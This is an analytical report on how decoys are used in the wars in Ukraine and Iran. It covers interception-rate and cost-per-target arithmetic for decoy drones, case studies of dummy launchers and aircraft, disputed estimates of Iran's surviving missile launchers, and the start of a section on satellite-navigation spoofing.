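An interception rate is the number of drones the defender stops divided by the number launched. Adding decoys changes both numbers and can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

Anokhin lists 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025, a hit rate of 17%. If all the hits came from the 3,065 armed drones, 29% of those got through, and Ukraine stopped only 71% of them, compared with 83% of all drones.

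The 29% is an upper limit, because some of the drones counted as hits may have been decoys. Anokhin's table counts every launch as either a hit or an interception, even a decoy that ran out of fuel over a field. Counting that decoy as an interception overstates how well the defence performed, while counting it as a hit overstates the damage. An air-defence crew that learned to recognise decoys and let them pass could save ammunition but lower its country's interception rate.

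Other figures also show that a drone that isn't intercepted doesn't always hit a separate target. In April 2026, Ukraine failed to intercept 722 drones and Russia hit 595 targets, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Some of the 722 drones may have crashed, missed or struck the same target as another drone.

Combining different types of drone in one interception rate causes the same problem even without decoys. Ukraine stopped 83% of the more than 1,900 drones, including Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas, that Russia launched between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026). But the rate was 77% for jet-powered drones and 91% for the others, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). The second group presumably included the decoys,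 so these figures don't show how well Ukraine did against the older armed Shaheds.

### The CSIS estimate of cost per target

In *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates what Russia pays for each target it hits. The paper uses records that Petro Ivaniuk compiled from the Ukrainian air force's social media posts. The records cover more than 14,700 one-way attack drones launched between 28 September 2022 and 28 December 2024.

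About 90% of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets, whether through interception or for other reasons. CSIS assumed a price of $35,000 per drone, which means Russia spends about $350,000 per target struck. The Kh-22, the best Russian missile by this measure, costs about $1 million per target struck, even though almost 95% of them arrive. But it carries about twenty times as much explosive, so it costs roughly one-seventh as much per pound delivered. CSIS argues for the Shahed on the grounds that its smaller warhead is enough for many targets.

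The study also estimates that Ukraine loses over $600,000 in value whenever it fires a missile costing slightly more than $1 million at a drone. This figure seems to be the missile's price minus the $350,000 that Russia spends per target struck. But the missile destroys only one drone, so the difference between their prices is closer to $965,000. Whether Ukraine should fire also depends on the damage the drone would do.

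The researchers acknowledge that their data don't separate decoys from armed drones. This matters because more than half of the launches came in the last four months of 2024, when decoys were already common. If decoys cost $3,000 each and Shaheds cost $35,000, a raid with 50 of each would cost $1.9 million, compared with $3.5 million for 100 Shaheds. If ten drones still got through, Russia would pay $190,000 per target.

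That correction makes the drone campaign look almost twice as efficient, because Russia paid less than CSIS assumed for the same ten hits. It doesn't show whether the decoys helped, since the fifty armed drones might have scored ten hits without them, at a cost of $175,000 per hit.

Russia's hit rate has also risen since then. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* puts it at 15–20% in 2025, with about 5,000 launches a month from May onwards. At $35,000 per drone, each target hit costs $175,000 to $233,000 before any correction for decoys.

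### Interceptor prices

Each ratio below is the price of a Russian drone divided by the price of one of three interceptors, so a ratio under 1 favours Russia. The interceptor drone's price comes from Maurin and the missile prices from CSIS.

| Interceptor | Price | Against a $3,000 Gerbera | Against a $50,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 1.2 | 20 |
| AIM-9X missile, fired from a NASAMS launcher | Slightly over $1 million | 0.003 | 0.05 |
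| Patriot PAC-3 missile | Over $3 million | 0.001 | 0.02 |

At Maurin's upper limit of $10,000 per decoy, a Sting clearly cost Ukraine less than the decoy cost Russia. At $3,000 per decoy, the two costs are about equal, and Ukraine spends more than Russia if it needs two Stings to bring down a Gerbera.

This doesn't make the whole raid a good trade for Russia, because most of the money spent on the raid goes into the armed drones. A hundred drones, sixty of them armed, cost about $3.1 million. Firing two Stings at each of the hundred costs $500,000, while firing one AIM-9X at each would cost over $100 million.

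Ukraine also uses heavy machine guns and jamming. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that a Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that electronic warfare could stop nearly half of the Geran drones in some night attacks. A jammer affects every vulnerable drone in range, so each extra decoy costs the jammer's operators very little.

Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors' combat flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March, and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. At one Sting interceptor per kill, that would cost about $9 million. The same number of AIM-9X missiles would cost at least $3.5 billion, but the difference greatly overstates the saving, since Ukraine could never have fired that many missiles and would have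 shot down some of the drones with guns.

Interception rates improved over the same period. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* reports that Ukraine intercepted 80% of drones in October 2025 and missed 1,077. In April 2026 Russia launched about a quarter more drones than in October, but Ukraine missed only 722 and intercepted about 89%. The rate reached 90.1% in June, according to Welsch (2026) in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. About a third of the drones were still decoys in April, so the improvement can't be due simply to Russia no longer sending them.

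The timing suggests that interceptor drones helped, though other defences and Russia's choice of targets also changed. The advantage may not last. The interception rate fell to 86.8% in July as Russia sent more jet-powered drones, and shooting one down can cost from $2,000 to $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*).

### Costs that prices leave out

A decoy uses up operators' time and radar time as well as the interceptor that destroys it. Someone has to follow it on radar and decide which weapon to use, and it can occupy a gun crew for as long as an armed drone would. CSIS describes drones cluttering radar screens while command centres decide where to fire their most capable missiles. If operators or radar time are in short supply, cheap interceptors solve only part of the problem.

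Civilians lose time and sleep too. The Kyiv region spent 20 hours under air alert during the first weekend of November 2024, according to the Associated Press. Frontliner reports that few people now respond to alerts for Shahed swarms. Decoys probably contribute to this by causing extra alerts in which little or nothing explodes. Some decoys also stray into other countries. Three crashed in Moldova in one week that November, and Russian drones have since entered Poland.

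The largest omitted cost may be the damage from armed drones that get through while the defenders are busy. Welsch calculates that July's drop in the interception rate, from 90.1% to 86.8%, led to 160 additional hits on infrastructure. At an assumed $1 million of damage per hit, the total would be $160 million, about thirteen times the price of one Sting for each of the 4,861 drones that Russia launched against civilian targets that month. Welsch attributes the drop mainly to faster drones, so this figure doesn't measure the decoys' effect. But it shows that a decoy that helps even a few armed drones get through could matter much more than one that uses up a Sting.

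The listed costs also leave out the factory space, transport and launch crews' time that Russia uses for decoys. Some of these resources could go to armed drones instead.

### Cameras, warheads and dummy missiles

Some decoys also collect information. The Associated Press describes one that sends back live video, which lets Russia locate Ukrainian air defences just before they shoot it down. Perepechko's *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts* reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Gerberas can detect air-defence positions and record the strikes of other drones. Israel's decoys served a similar purpose over the Bekaa Valley in 1982. A decoy shot down with a cheap bullet may still be worth its price if it reveals the position of a missile launcher.

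Others carry explosives. Anokhin mentions small shaped charges on some, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes a newer model with a warhead. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), Russian forces also use Gerberas with cameras and radio control to chase moving targets behind the front. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* reports that Gerberas now carry small attack drones to their targets. The official counts may therefore use "decoy" for a type of aircraft, whether or not it is harmless.

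Ignoring Gerberas is risky even if only a few carry small warheads. If a warhead would do $100,000 of damage, then under the earlier firing rule it is worth firing a $2,500 interceptor that works 80% of the time when more than about 3% of Gerberas are armed.

In 2026 Russia also began putting fake missiles on real Shaheds. It had fitted some Shaheds with real R-60 missiles, which can shoot down aircraft, in late 2025, and according to CSIS, others were flying with dummies within four months of the first one. Beskrestnov told Kyiv Post (*Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*) that the dummies were meant to scare off Ukrainian aircraft and attract interceptor teams, which would all want to destroy such an "important" target.

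A dummy missile that scares off a helicopter protects the Shahed carrying it, but one that attracts several interceptor teams makes that Shahed more likely to be lost while giving the others a better chance of getting through. The real missiles make the dummies credible, and a dummy adds very little weight or cost if it is only a hollow tube. No published counts show how aircrews or interceptor teams reacted, so the dummies' effect is unknown.

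Ukraine uses decoys in its own attacks on Russia. Besides the Spectr, it has a model made by Slobidka Aerocompany. *Deceptively Simple* describes its body as a plastic pipe, which radar waves pass through, with a reflector inside and a small electric motor in the nose. The drone falls when its battery runs out. Ukraine also launches American MALD decoys from MiG-29 fighters to help its cruise missiles get through. MALDs probably fool more advanced radars, but they are in short supply and need an aircraft to launch them.

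The pipe drone seems cheap enough to be useful even if only a few draw fire, though the article gives no price and no launch or interception figures. It shows that Ukraine, like Russia, considers decoys worth building, but not how well they work.

### Whether decoys improved Russia's results

If decoys greatly helped armed drones get through, raids with more decoys might be expected to have higher hit rates. In December 2025 the opposite happened. Anokhin gives figures for four very large raids that combined drones with missiles, and subtracting them from the monthly totals gives the rest:

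| December 2025 | Armed drones' share | Hits per launch | Hits per armed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large combined raids | 56% | 8% | 14% |
| All other launches | 63% | 25% | 40% |

(The last column assumes that no decoy counted as a hit.)

The comparison doesn't show that decoys are useless, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Large raids often go deep into Ukraine, which gives defenders more time to shoot, while many smaller attacks hit places near the border or the front. Without their decoys, the large raids might have done even worse than 14%.

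Comparing the four large raids avoids some of this problem. The raid with the most decoys, on 5–6 December, had the highest hit rate per armed drone, at 20%. The other three ranged from 8% to 18%. But the estimate of 300 armed drones that night is rough, and if it is too low, the calculated share of decoys and hit rate are both too high. Four raids are also too few to establish a pattern.

The trend over time is no clearer. In the second half of 2024, when more than half of the drones were reportedly decoys, less than 6% of launches hit a discernible target. By December 2025, with decoys at 40%, the rate was 17%. A smaller share of decoys automatically raises the hit rate per launch, but going from 50% armed drones to 60% would raise a 6% rate only to about 7%. Most of the increase must have another explanation, such as a change in how hits were counted or better armed drones. Anokhin points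 to targets closer to the front, antennas that resist jamming, and cameras that let operators steer around defences. He also thinks the constant large number of drones, which includes decoys, wears down Ukraine's defences.

Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, according to CSIS, and an apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to a flaw in the drones' antenna. Antennas alone may be able to cause changes this large, and a modest benefit from decoys would be hard to see next to them.

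Yet even a modest benefit would justify the decoys' cost. The 2,066 decoys Russia launched in December 2025 cost about $6.2 million at $3,000 each. The same money would have bought 124 more Shaheds at $50,000 each, and if 29% of those had got through, they would have added 36 hits. The decoys were therefore the better purchase if they were responsible for more than 36 of the month's 886 hits, or about 4%. At $10,000 per decoy, the threshold rises to about 120 hits, or 13%. Monthly hits varied from 737 to 989 between September and December, so an effect of 4% could easily go unnoticed.

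Decoys might also help missiles get through rather than drones, and a count of drone hits would not show that. In July 2026 Ukraine intercepted only 28% of ballistic missiles and 68% of cruise missiles, according to Welsch. For ballistic missiles, a shortage of interceptors is a simpler explanation than decoys. Frontliner points out that Russia was launching more than 100 a month while the manufacturer could build at most 52 PAC-3 interceptors. Decoys more plausibly help cruise missiles, since more of the weapons that can stop them may also have to deal with drones.

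Russia's choices provide some indirect evidence that decoys work. It planned to build about 50,000 of them in 2026, alongside 60,000 attack drones. According to CSIS, Russia's drone programme quickly drops modifications that don't work, such as a Starlink satellite terminal found on a drone in 2024. Russian planners have kept the decoys for more than two years, so they presumably think they help. They can see which of their drones stop transmitting and where, but they don't know which interceptors Ukraine fired at decoys.

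The published counts show that Russia uses decoys heavily. They are consistent with a benefit large enough to justify the price, but they don't show that there is one. A better test would compare raids on the same city with similar numbers of missiles and armed drones but different numbers of decoys. It would also need Ukraine's records of which drones each crew engaged and which ones it had to leave alone. Those records would be very useful to Russia.

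## Case reports and damage estimates: dummy targets in Ukraine and Iran

Most of the evidence on ground decoys comes from single strikes, in which a video shows an explosion and someone says the target was a dummy. There are also intelligence estimates of how many missile launchers survived in Iran, where US and Israeli aircraft hunted them for over five weeks in 2026. Nobody publishes nightly counts of fake launchers and the missiles fired at them.

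### Four dummies in Ukraine

The best-known Ukrainian cases involve copies of four Western systems: the HIMARS and M270 rocket launchers, the Patriot air-defence system and the F-16 fighter.

| Dummy | Weapons it reportedly drew | Price of those weapons | Who said it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden HIMARS launchers, summer 2022 | At least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles | $10–65 million in total | An unnamed Ukrainian official |
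| Patriot launchers and radar, July 2024 | 1 Iskander-M ballistic missile | $1–3 million | The commander of Ukraine's air force |
| Inflatable M270 launcher, August 2024 | 1 Iskander-M ballistic missile | $1–3 million | A blogger |
| F-16 fighter, January 2026 | 2 attack drones | Thousands of dollars each | The Russian unit that hit it |

The reports on these strikes don't include the cost of the dummies. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly*, which gives the missile prices, also gives costs for a simpler dummy, a copy of the Stugna anti-tank missile launcher. Volunteers in western Ukraine built up to 200 of these from metal, wood and drainpipes. The first ones cost $78 to $104 each and later ones about $26. In a video from the front, a soldier says that the Russians fire twenty shells, worth $20,000 in total, at each dummy. That would be at least 190 times what the dummy cost, but it is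 one soldier's estimate, and he may have been thinking of the dummies that drew the most fire.

The Washington Post first reported on the HIMARS decoys in August 2022. Russian drones spotted the wooden launchers and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired the Kalibrs. The newspaper's reporters looked at photographs of the replicas and interviewed senior American and Ukrainian officials, but the count of ten missiles comes from a single official. He was describing the decoys' first few weeks in the field, which Ukrainska Pravda changed to their first week when it retold the story. The trade looks good for Ukraine even on cautious assumptions, since five Kalibrs at the lowest price cost as much as a hundred wooden launchers at $50,000 each.

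Price may also understate the benefit of decoys. American officials believed that Russia was running low on precision missiles and that export controls on microchips were making them hard to replace. The military analyst Rob Lee pointed out that a Kalibr fired at a dummy in a field can't hit a Ukrainian city.

An American diplomat told the Post that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Pentagon had supplied 16 and said that all were accounted for, though the Post couldn't verify how many still worked. Decoys would explain the excess claims, but so would two units reporting the same strike, a lorry mistaken for a launcher from above, or fabrication. American allies had also sent M270s, similar launchers that a Russian crew might have reported as HIMARS.

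The inflatable M270 launcher fooled Russian forces because a real one had just been nearby. According to Kyiv Post, they were following a launcher that had fired rockets in support of Ukraine's operation in the Kursk region. They lost sight of it, and a drone then seemed to find it among trees near Chervona Dibrova, in Sumy region. Rivero (2024), in *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps*, adds that the drone's crew found the decoy by scanning a tree line and saw its front end. That partial view was enough to convince them because they expected a launcher to be hiding nearby.

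A Prague-based blogger first claimed that it was a dummy, made by the Czech company Inflatech. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* reports that the designer Viktor Talanov also recognised his own work in a Russian video of a strike on an M270, which may be the same video. Talanov should know his own designs, but a story about one of them fooling the Russians is also good advertising. None of the three accounts cites a Ukrainian official or a photograph of the remains, so the case is plausible but unconfirmed.

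The F-16 is the best-confirmed fake of the four because the attackers admitted it. On 26 January 2026, Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, struck it at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 kilometres from the front. SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that Rubicon itself called the target a mock-up for training technicians. Other observers thought it was a plywood decoy made by Apate, a Ukrainian volunteer group. Its air intake was square instead of rounded, and its wings drooped.

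This dummy was much less clearly a good investment. The first drone hit the wall of the aircraft's shelter and the second hit the aircraft, according to the model-kit maker Eduard, so Russia used at least two. At thousands of dollars each, the two drones could still have cost less than a full-size plywood fighter. According to Charter 97 (2026), the Ukrainian air force had not used Kanatove since a missile strike in July 2022, which makes it harder to argue that the dummy saved a real F-16. Rubicon may have known that the target was fake before the drones arrived and wanted a video to show how far they could fly.

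Ukraine could also use real F-16s as decoys. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) describes retired aircraft, no longer able to fly, that the United States supplied for training. Two of them stood behind President Zelenskyy when he announced the arrival of the first F-16s in August 2024. They had the right shape, but observers noticed missing safety markings and the wrong antennas on the nose, which a drone pilot on a final approach would probably miss.

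In July 2024 Russia published a video of a strike near the port of Yuzhne and said it had hit two Patriot launchers and a radar. Mykola Oleshchuk, then commander of Ukraine's air force, replied that they were decoys designed to waste Russian missiles. He may have been right, but he would have had good reason to say so even if the launchers had been real.

In their Modern War Institute article, Alexander and Burlison say the decoys' success is clear from Russia's claims to have destroyed up to ten Patriot systems, more than Ukraine had received. But "system" in a Russian statement could mean a whole battery, one of its several launchers, or its radar. Russia could therefore have damaged ten launchers without destroying a whole battery or hitting any decoys.

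An anonymous decoy maker told Ukrainska Pravda that every dummy Patriot destroyed means a real one was spared. That is true only if the Russians would otherwise have found a real Patriot and hit it with the same weapon.

### Why Russian crews fired

In all four cases, people seem to have chosen the target from video. Kalibrs and Iskanders fly to coordinates that someone has entered, and Euromaidan Press describes the drone that hit the F-16 as a first-person-view model, which a pilot steers through its camera. These cases therefore show how people mistake dummies for real equipment, but they don't test software that selects its own targets.

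The crews were working from poor images. According to the Post, the wooden HIMARS could be indistinguishable from the real thing through a drone's camera. Analysts at home could judge the F-16 more easily because they could pause the video at its closest and clearest frames and compare the intake with photographs.

Russian crews also had incentives to fire without checking that a target was real. In July 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered his generals to prioritise destroying Ukraine's long-range artillery. Rivero reports that Russia offered bounties for HIMARS, Western tanks and other equipment, which led to trigger-happy operators and dishonest reporting. If a video of an explosion is enough to earn the bounty, an operator gains as much from hitting a convincing dummy as from hitting a launcher, and the army pays for the missile. Anyone who later notices that the target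 was a dummy may prefer not to report it. Bounties don't directly affect targeting software, but the people who set its threshold for accepting a target might have similar incentives if their superiors reward them for strikes.

Ukrainian crews made the dummies look as if they were in use. Shortly before the first real HIMARS launcher arrived, one large company built a replica on a modified truck, and a crew drove it around as bait. Someone involved in the project told Ukrainska Pravda that only an expert could tell it was a replica, from the sound of the gears. People in another vehicle used special equipment to look for informers reporting its movements to Russia, so the replica was useful even when nobody fired at it.

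Crews also had little time, because a rocket launcher can drive away while they check whether it is real. The firing rule from missile defence can be extended to show how much this matters. Suppose a crew thinks there is an even chance that the launcher in the trees is real. Destroying a real one is worth $10 million to Russia, and the missile costs $3 million and works 80% of the time. Firing at once gains $1 million on average:

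0.5 × 0.8 × $10 million − $3 million = $1 million

If the crew waits for a second drone that can show whether the target is real, the crew will fire only at a real launcher. Waiting gains $2.5 million on average if the launcher stays where it is. Waiting is better unless a real launcher has more than a 60% chance of leaving first.

If the crew has a $50,000 attack drone instead of the missile, firing at once gains $3.95 million and waiting gains at most $3.975 million, so it should fire immediately if there is even a 1% chance that a real launcher will leave. Crews with cheap weapons therefore have little reason to check their targets. They are likely to fall for decoys more often, but each mistake will cost them much less.

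### Failures and Russian dummies

The decoy maker who talked about the Patriots also told Ukrainska Pravda that dummies can do harm if units scatter them without a plan. He said the Russians then scout more thoroughly instead of firing haphazardly, and may find the real equipment too. He said he was speaking out so that army leaders would learn about the misuse. His warning deserves some weight because it doesn't help to sell decoys.

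He also said that military experts believe proper use of dummies can reduce equipment losses by 30–50%. He named no experts and cited no trial, so this figure is no more reliable than the untraceable ones in other articles about decoys.

A realistic decoy doesn't necessarily draw fire. After Ukraine retreated from Avdiivka in early 2024, Russian troops carried off a mock-up of a Sentinel radar. Pro-war Russian channels admired it and wrote that it was hard to recognise as a fake even on the ground. It was still intact enough to carry away, so perhaps the Russians had never noticed it or had more valuable targets.

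Oleksandr Kamyshin, who was Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, proposed mixing several kinds of dummy. A delivery of Archer howitzers might come with nine decoys: three inflatable, three plywood and three high-precision. The cheap ones would fool fewer observers, but the mixture would keep all the decoys from failing at once if the enemy learned to recognise one design.

Talanov argues that even a decoy the enemy recognises can be useful, especially if its crew moves it afterwards, because it makes the enemy doubt what they see. Fewer real launchers would then come under fire, although the attacker wouldn't waste any weapons. A drone operator who has recently attacked an inflatable decoy might well hesitate over the next launcher, but this is Talanov's theory, and he gives no count of real launchers that escaped this way.

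Russia also uses ground decoys. Forces News mentions inflatable fighters on Russia's northern airfields and fake T-72 tanks in Ukraine. Rivero writes that Russia moved equipment out of range of Western weapons and put out decoys to make Ukraine waste those weapons. Neither source reports how many Ukrainian weapons hit the dummies. Ukraine has no reason to publish that number while it is asking its allies for more ammunition, so the shortage of reported Russian successes doesn't mean Russian decoys are worse than Ukraine's.

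### Estimates of Iran's surviving launchers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and bombed it until a ceasefire on 7 April. One of their main aims was to destroy its ballistic missiles and the mobile launchers that fire them. Estimates of how many launchers survived went up after the bombing stopped:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Israeli air force | About 300 launchers neutralised |
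| 6 March | Israeli military | Over 60% neutralised, 100–200 left |
| 11 March | Israel's chief of staff | About two-thirds destroyed |
| Early April | Israeli military officials | 20–25% operational |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% still in the field |

The Israeli figures for March appeared in All Israel News' *Pace of Iranian missile strikes plummets* (2026), Shoval's *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out* (2026) and Vilches Arguello's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). Both April estimates come from a CNN report by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. The May estimate comes from a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. intelligence shows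 Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. The Washington Post had published a similar figure, about 75%, a week earlier, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

The Israeli numbers for early March are consistent with each other. If 300 launchers were out of action and 100 to 200 remained, Iran had started with 400 to 500 and lost 60–75% of them. This makes the later American estimates more surprising, because the two countries were bombing the same launchers, yet by May the Americans thought that only about 30% were missing.

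American politicians made much larger claims than the intelligence agencies. Two weeks into the war, the White House wrote that Iran's whole ballistic missile capacity was "functionally destroyed", but Israelis were still running to shelters in late March, as Jewish Insider (2026) reported. A Pentagon spokesman called CNN's report "completely wrong". The administration preferred to cite the fall in Iranian missile and drone attacks, which it put at 90%.

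That fall is evidence of damage, but it doesn't measure how many launchers survived, because launchers that stay hidden don't fire, as with the Scud crews in 1991. Iran was still firing about 20 missiles a day in early April, often one or two at a time, according to Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says*, which summarises another New York Times report. Officials thought that Iran was saving its missiles for later and that disagreements within its government made large salvos difficult.

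### Decoys, tunnels and the meaning of "intact"

Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* describes "ghost launch sites" in remote deserts, where Iran's Revolutionary Guards placed fake launchers made of fibreglass and wood to deceive aircraft and satellites. Special pigments and conductive materials gave the launchers a realistic radar echo, so they could also deceive satellites that use radar instead of cameras. Ynet cites American press reports that Israeli and US jets bombed such sites more than once, but gives no dates, places or total for these strikes.

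The clearest statement about the decoys' effect is in Daily News Egypt's summary, which reports that US officials didn't know how many of the targets they had destroyed were dummies rather than real launchers. Their estimates of Iran's pre-war arsenal were also imprecise, especially for launchers in caves and bunkers.

These two problems make each other worse. An analyst who can't see the surviving launchers has to estimate their number by subtracting kills from the prewar total. Dummies inflate the kill count, and launchers that nobody knew about make the prewar total too low. Both errors cause the analyst to underestimate how many launchers are left.

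A third problem is that the estimates may count surviving launchers differently. Israel excluded launchers trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance, while the American estimate in April may have included them, according to Britzky and colleagues. This could explain the whole gap between 20–25% and one half without any decoys. But if the April figure already included buried launchers, digging them out can't explain the later rise to 70%.

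The following example shows two ways in which the estimates could have come about, for every 100 launchers that Iran had before the war. The numbers are invented to fit the published percentages:

| | No dummies hit | 20 dummies hit |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers really destroyed | 50 | 30 |
| Dummies that analysts count as destroyed launchers | 0 | 20 |
| Launchers buried in tunnels | 25 | 25 |
| Launchers free to move | 25 | 45 |
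| Apparently left in April, without buried launchers | 25 | 25 |
| Apparently left in April, with buried launchers | 50 | 50 |
| Usable in May after Iran digs out the buried ones | 50, or 70 with 20 repaired or replaced | 70 |

Analysts would see the same percentages in April whether or not the bombers had hit any dummies. In May they would find 70 usable launchers either way, if Iran had repaired or replaced 20 in the case where no dummies were hit. The published percentages are therefore consistent with anything from no successful decoys to many. The April estimate was also only "roughly half", and the analysts may not have known about all the buried launchers, so launchers dug out since then could still account for some of the rise.

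The evidence that tunnels protected Iran's launchers is much stronger than the evidence that decoys did. Two of CNN's sources said a primary reason Iran had kept so many launchers was that it could move them underground. They also mentioned that crews drove away quickly after firing. According to the article in the Inquirer, American commanders had a limited supply of bombs that could penetrate deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea, so they sealed many tunnel entrances instead of trying to destroy everything inside. By early May Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites.

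Some of this work was visible in commercial satellite images. Ynet reports that CNN found Iran had cleared at least 50 entrances at 18 missile sites after the ceasefire. Even Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said on 16 April that Iran was digging out its remaining launchers and missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran deja vu* (2026). Nobody has published comparable evidence on the dummies, such as a list of struck sites that turned out to be fake.

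Wording also accounts for some of the apparent recovery. Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026) describes 30 of Iran's 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz as "rebuilt". The New York Times reported that Iran had restored operational access to them, which may have meant little more than clearing rubble from the entrances. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, told Congress that American strikes had destroyed more than 85% of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry. He was referring to factories, so his statement could be true even if most of the launchers had survived.

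There is also some evidence that many of the launchers hit in an earlier war were real. Israel reportedly destroyed 150 to 200 Iranian launchers during twelve days of fighting in June 2025. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* reports that Israeli military videos give the impression that most were destroyed with their missiles still on board. A wooden missile wouldn't explode like a fuelled one unless its builders had prepared for this, but a French defence journal cited by Ukrainska Pravda recommends dummies with a mechanism that imitates an explosion and fire. The Israeli military also chose which videos to release, and had little reason to include strikes that looked disappointing.

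Estimates of Iran's remaining missiles disagree just as widely, and launcher decoys can't explain that. In April, Israeli ministers heard that Iran had only 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. A month later, US intelligence thought Iran had kept about 70% of its missile stockpile. In June, President Trump said 22% was left, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026).

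The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that by mid-November, American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Even the lower number was over half of the pre-war stockpile, which implies that Iran had started with fewer than 3,000. If Trump's 22% was right, Iran had at most about 660 in June. At the reported production rate of 50 a month, it could have built 250 more by November, bringing the total to about 900. So either Trump's figure was much too low or the November estimate is too high. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

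How much the attackers wasted on Iran's decoys is also unknown. The US used over 1,000 Tomahawk missiles and about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles in the war, and replacing them will take years. If even 5% of them hit dummies, Iran's fibreglass launchers were an excellent investment. But no public source gives the actual share, and aircraft drop much cheaper bombs on many targets they can reach safely.

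### Who benefits from a decoy story

In early March 2026 an AI-generated image spread online that appeared to show an Iranian airfield from above, with jets painted on the ground and a bomb crater where one had been. Islam used Google's detection tool to identify the image as AI-generated, and reports in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* that one Facebook post with it received more than 224,000 reactions. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, lists other signs that fact-checkers had found, such as identical jets that were far too large for the nearby buildings.

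The image followed a real dispute over an infrared video that the Israeli military had published on 4 March, showing a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Some viewers thought the helicopter was a painting, while others argued from the movement of the smoke that it was real. According to NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?*, the Israeli military didn't respond. Its silence isn't evidence for either side, since armies rarely answer arguments on social media.

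Governments have an interest in how these strikes are reported. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), published in July by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, used American strike videos to argue that the United States had run out of real targets and was bombing crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Some of those targets may well have been worthless, but Iranian state media would hardly have admitted that a video showed the loss of a working launcher. The Pentagon has the opposite incentive, to count every explosion as a kill. The Tehran Times also published a forged satellite image of a destroyed American radar, made by editing a year-old picture with AI.

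Claims can also become exaggerated in retelling without anyone lying. The New York Times report, as Daily News Egypt summarises it, says that American officials were uncertain how many of the destroyed targets were dummies. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* describes the same report as expressing a belief that many of the targeted locations contained dummy installations. A reader who saw only the second version would think that analysts had found many decoys, when they didn't know how many there were.

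Most decoys never appear in any news story. The steel and mining group Metinvest had delivered more than 250 mock-ups to Ukraine's army by September 2023, and nobody outside the army knows what happened to most of them. If ten strike videos had appeared, they would be consistent with hits on only ten of 250 dummies or on all 250. A dummy that is never attacked produces no strike video, and its unit has little reason to tell journalists about it.

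Some successes also stay secret, because a crew that wants the Russians to keep attacking its wooden radars has reason to let them believe they destroyed real ones. Ukraine's General Staff told Ukrainska Pravda that the use of fake weapons "is not for public discussion". Public cases may therefore over-represent decoys that the enemy had already seen through, since revealing those tells the enemy nothing new. This bias runs opposite to the more obvious one towards success stories, and outsiders cannot tell which is stronger.

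The most credible statements are those that embarrass the people who make them. Two examples are Rubicon's admission about the F-16 and American officials' stated uncertainty about their own kills, although calling the F-16 a training aid was less embarrassing for Rubicon than admitting that the unit had fallen for a decoy. In Kosovo, investigators could eventually visit the sites and count wrecks. If investigators can do the same in Iran, they will arrive long after Iran began clearing the rubble, and a burnt fibreglass launcher is easier to remove than a tank.

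## Field reports on deceiving the machine: false signals and onboard recognition

The wooden HIMARS and the inflatable M270 had to fool people watching a screen. Many of the weapons over Ukraine rely instead on satellite-navigation receivers or image-recognition software, and each side tries to deceive the other's systems.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates where it is from the arrival times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time, and the signal's delay gives the distance. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance:

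measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

With four satellites, the receiver has enough equations to find its three coordinates and the clock error.

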